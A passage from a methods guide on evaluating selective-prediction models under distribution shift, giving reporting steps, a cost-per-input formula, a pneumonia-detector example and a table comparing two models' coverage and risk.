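2. **Say what counts as a positive.** Give the formula too, because names aren't reliable. The Trust Index of Ao and colleagues is an accuracy, but *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) uses the same name for an F1 score.
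3. **Give the implied coverage.** Report the coverage at which restricted AUPRC stops, the number of predictions accepted by then, and the number of errors among them, with an interval.
4. **Fix the threshold on source data.** Use labelled examples from before the shift that are not part of the test set.
5. **Apply that threshold unchanged to each test set.** Report realized selective risk and coverage for the source test set and for every shifted set separately, and by group where there is enough data. If someone resets the threshold to restore coverage, report that as an additional result.

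Pooling the familiar and shifted test sets would hide the difference in performance between them. In the weather data from *Shifts*, a group of models classified precipitation correctly in 68.2% of familiar cases and 46.7% of shifted ones, but the combined accuracy was 57.3%.

Once the cost ratio is fixed, realized coverage $c$ and selective risk $R$ give the cost per input, in abstentions:

$$x\,c\,R+(1-c)$$

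Abstaining on everything gives a loss of 1, so the system is worth using only if $R$ is below $1/x$. Suppose $x=20$ and the pneumonia detector accepts predictions above 95% confidence. Its loss is 0.43 at the first hospital, where it has 77% coverage and 1.3% risk, and 2.5 at the second, where it has 50% coverage and 20% risk.

The example below applies the procedure to models A and B, with $\rho=0.25$, $x=10$ and correct predictions as the positives. A dash marks a result that can't be obtained from their 20 ranked predictions.

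| Result | Model A | Model B | What 20 items cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | 60% | 60% | Small differences in accuracy |
| Restricted AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.64 | Which model is better at the top |
| Implied coverage | 15% | 20% | |
| Errors among accepted predictions | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 | The error rate, which could be 63% for A and 75% for B |
| Selective risk at 25% coverage | 20% | 20% | Whether the tie is real, with one error each |
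| Coverage at 10% risk | 20% | 65% | Whether the risk would stay below 10% on new data |
| Coverage at 5% risk | 20% | Unable | Whether B is truly unable, since one error decides it |
| False positive rate at 95% true positive rate | 100% | 12.5% | The 95% point, since 11 of 12 is 92% |
| Lowest cost per input | 0.80 | 0.85 | The cost in use, since the labels chose these thresholds |
| ECUAS$_0$ | – | – | Needs confidence values, not just ranks |
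| Risk and coverage at a threshold fixed on source data | – | – | Needs separate data to set the threshold |
| Risk and coverage on each shifted set | – | – | Needs labelled shifted data |
| Results by group | – | – | Needs group labels and far more items |

At a tolerated risk of 10%, B can answer more than three times as many inputs as A, but at 5% only A can answer any.
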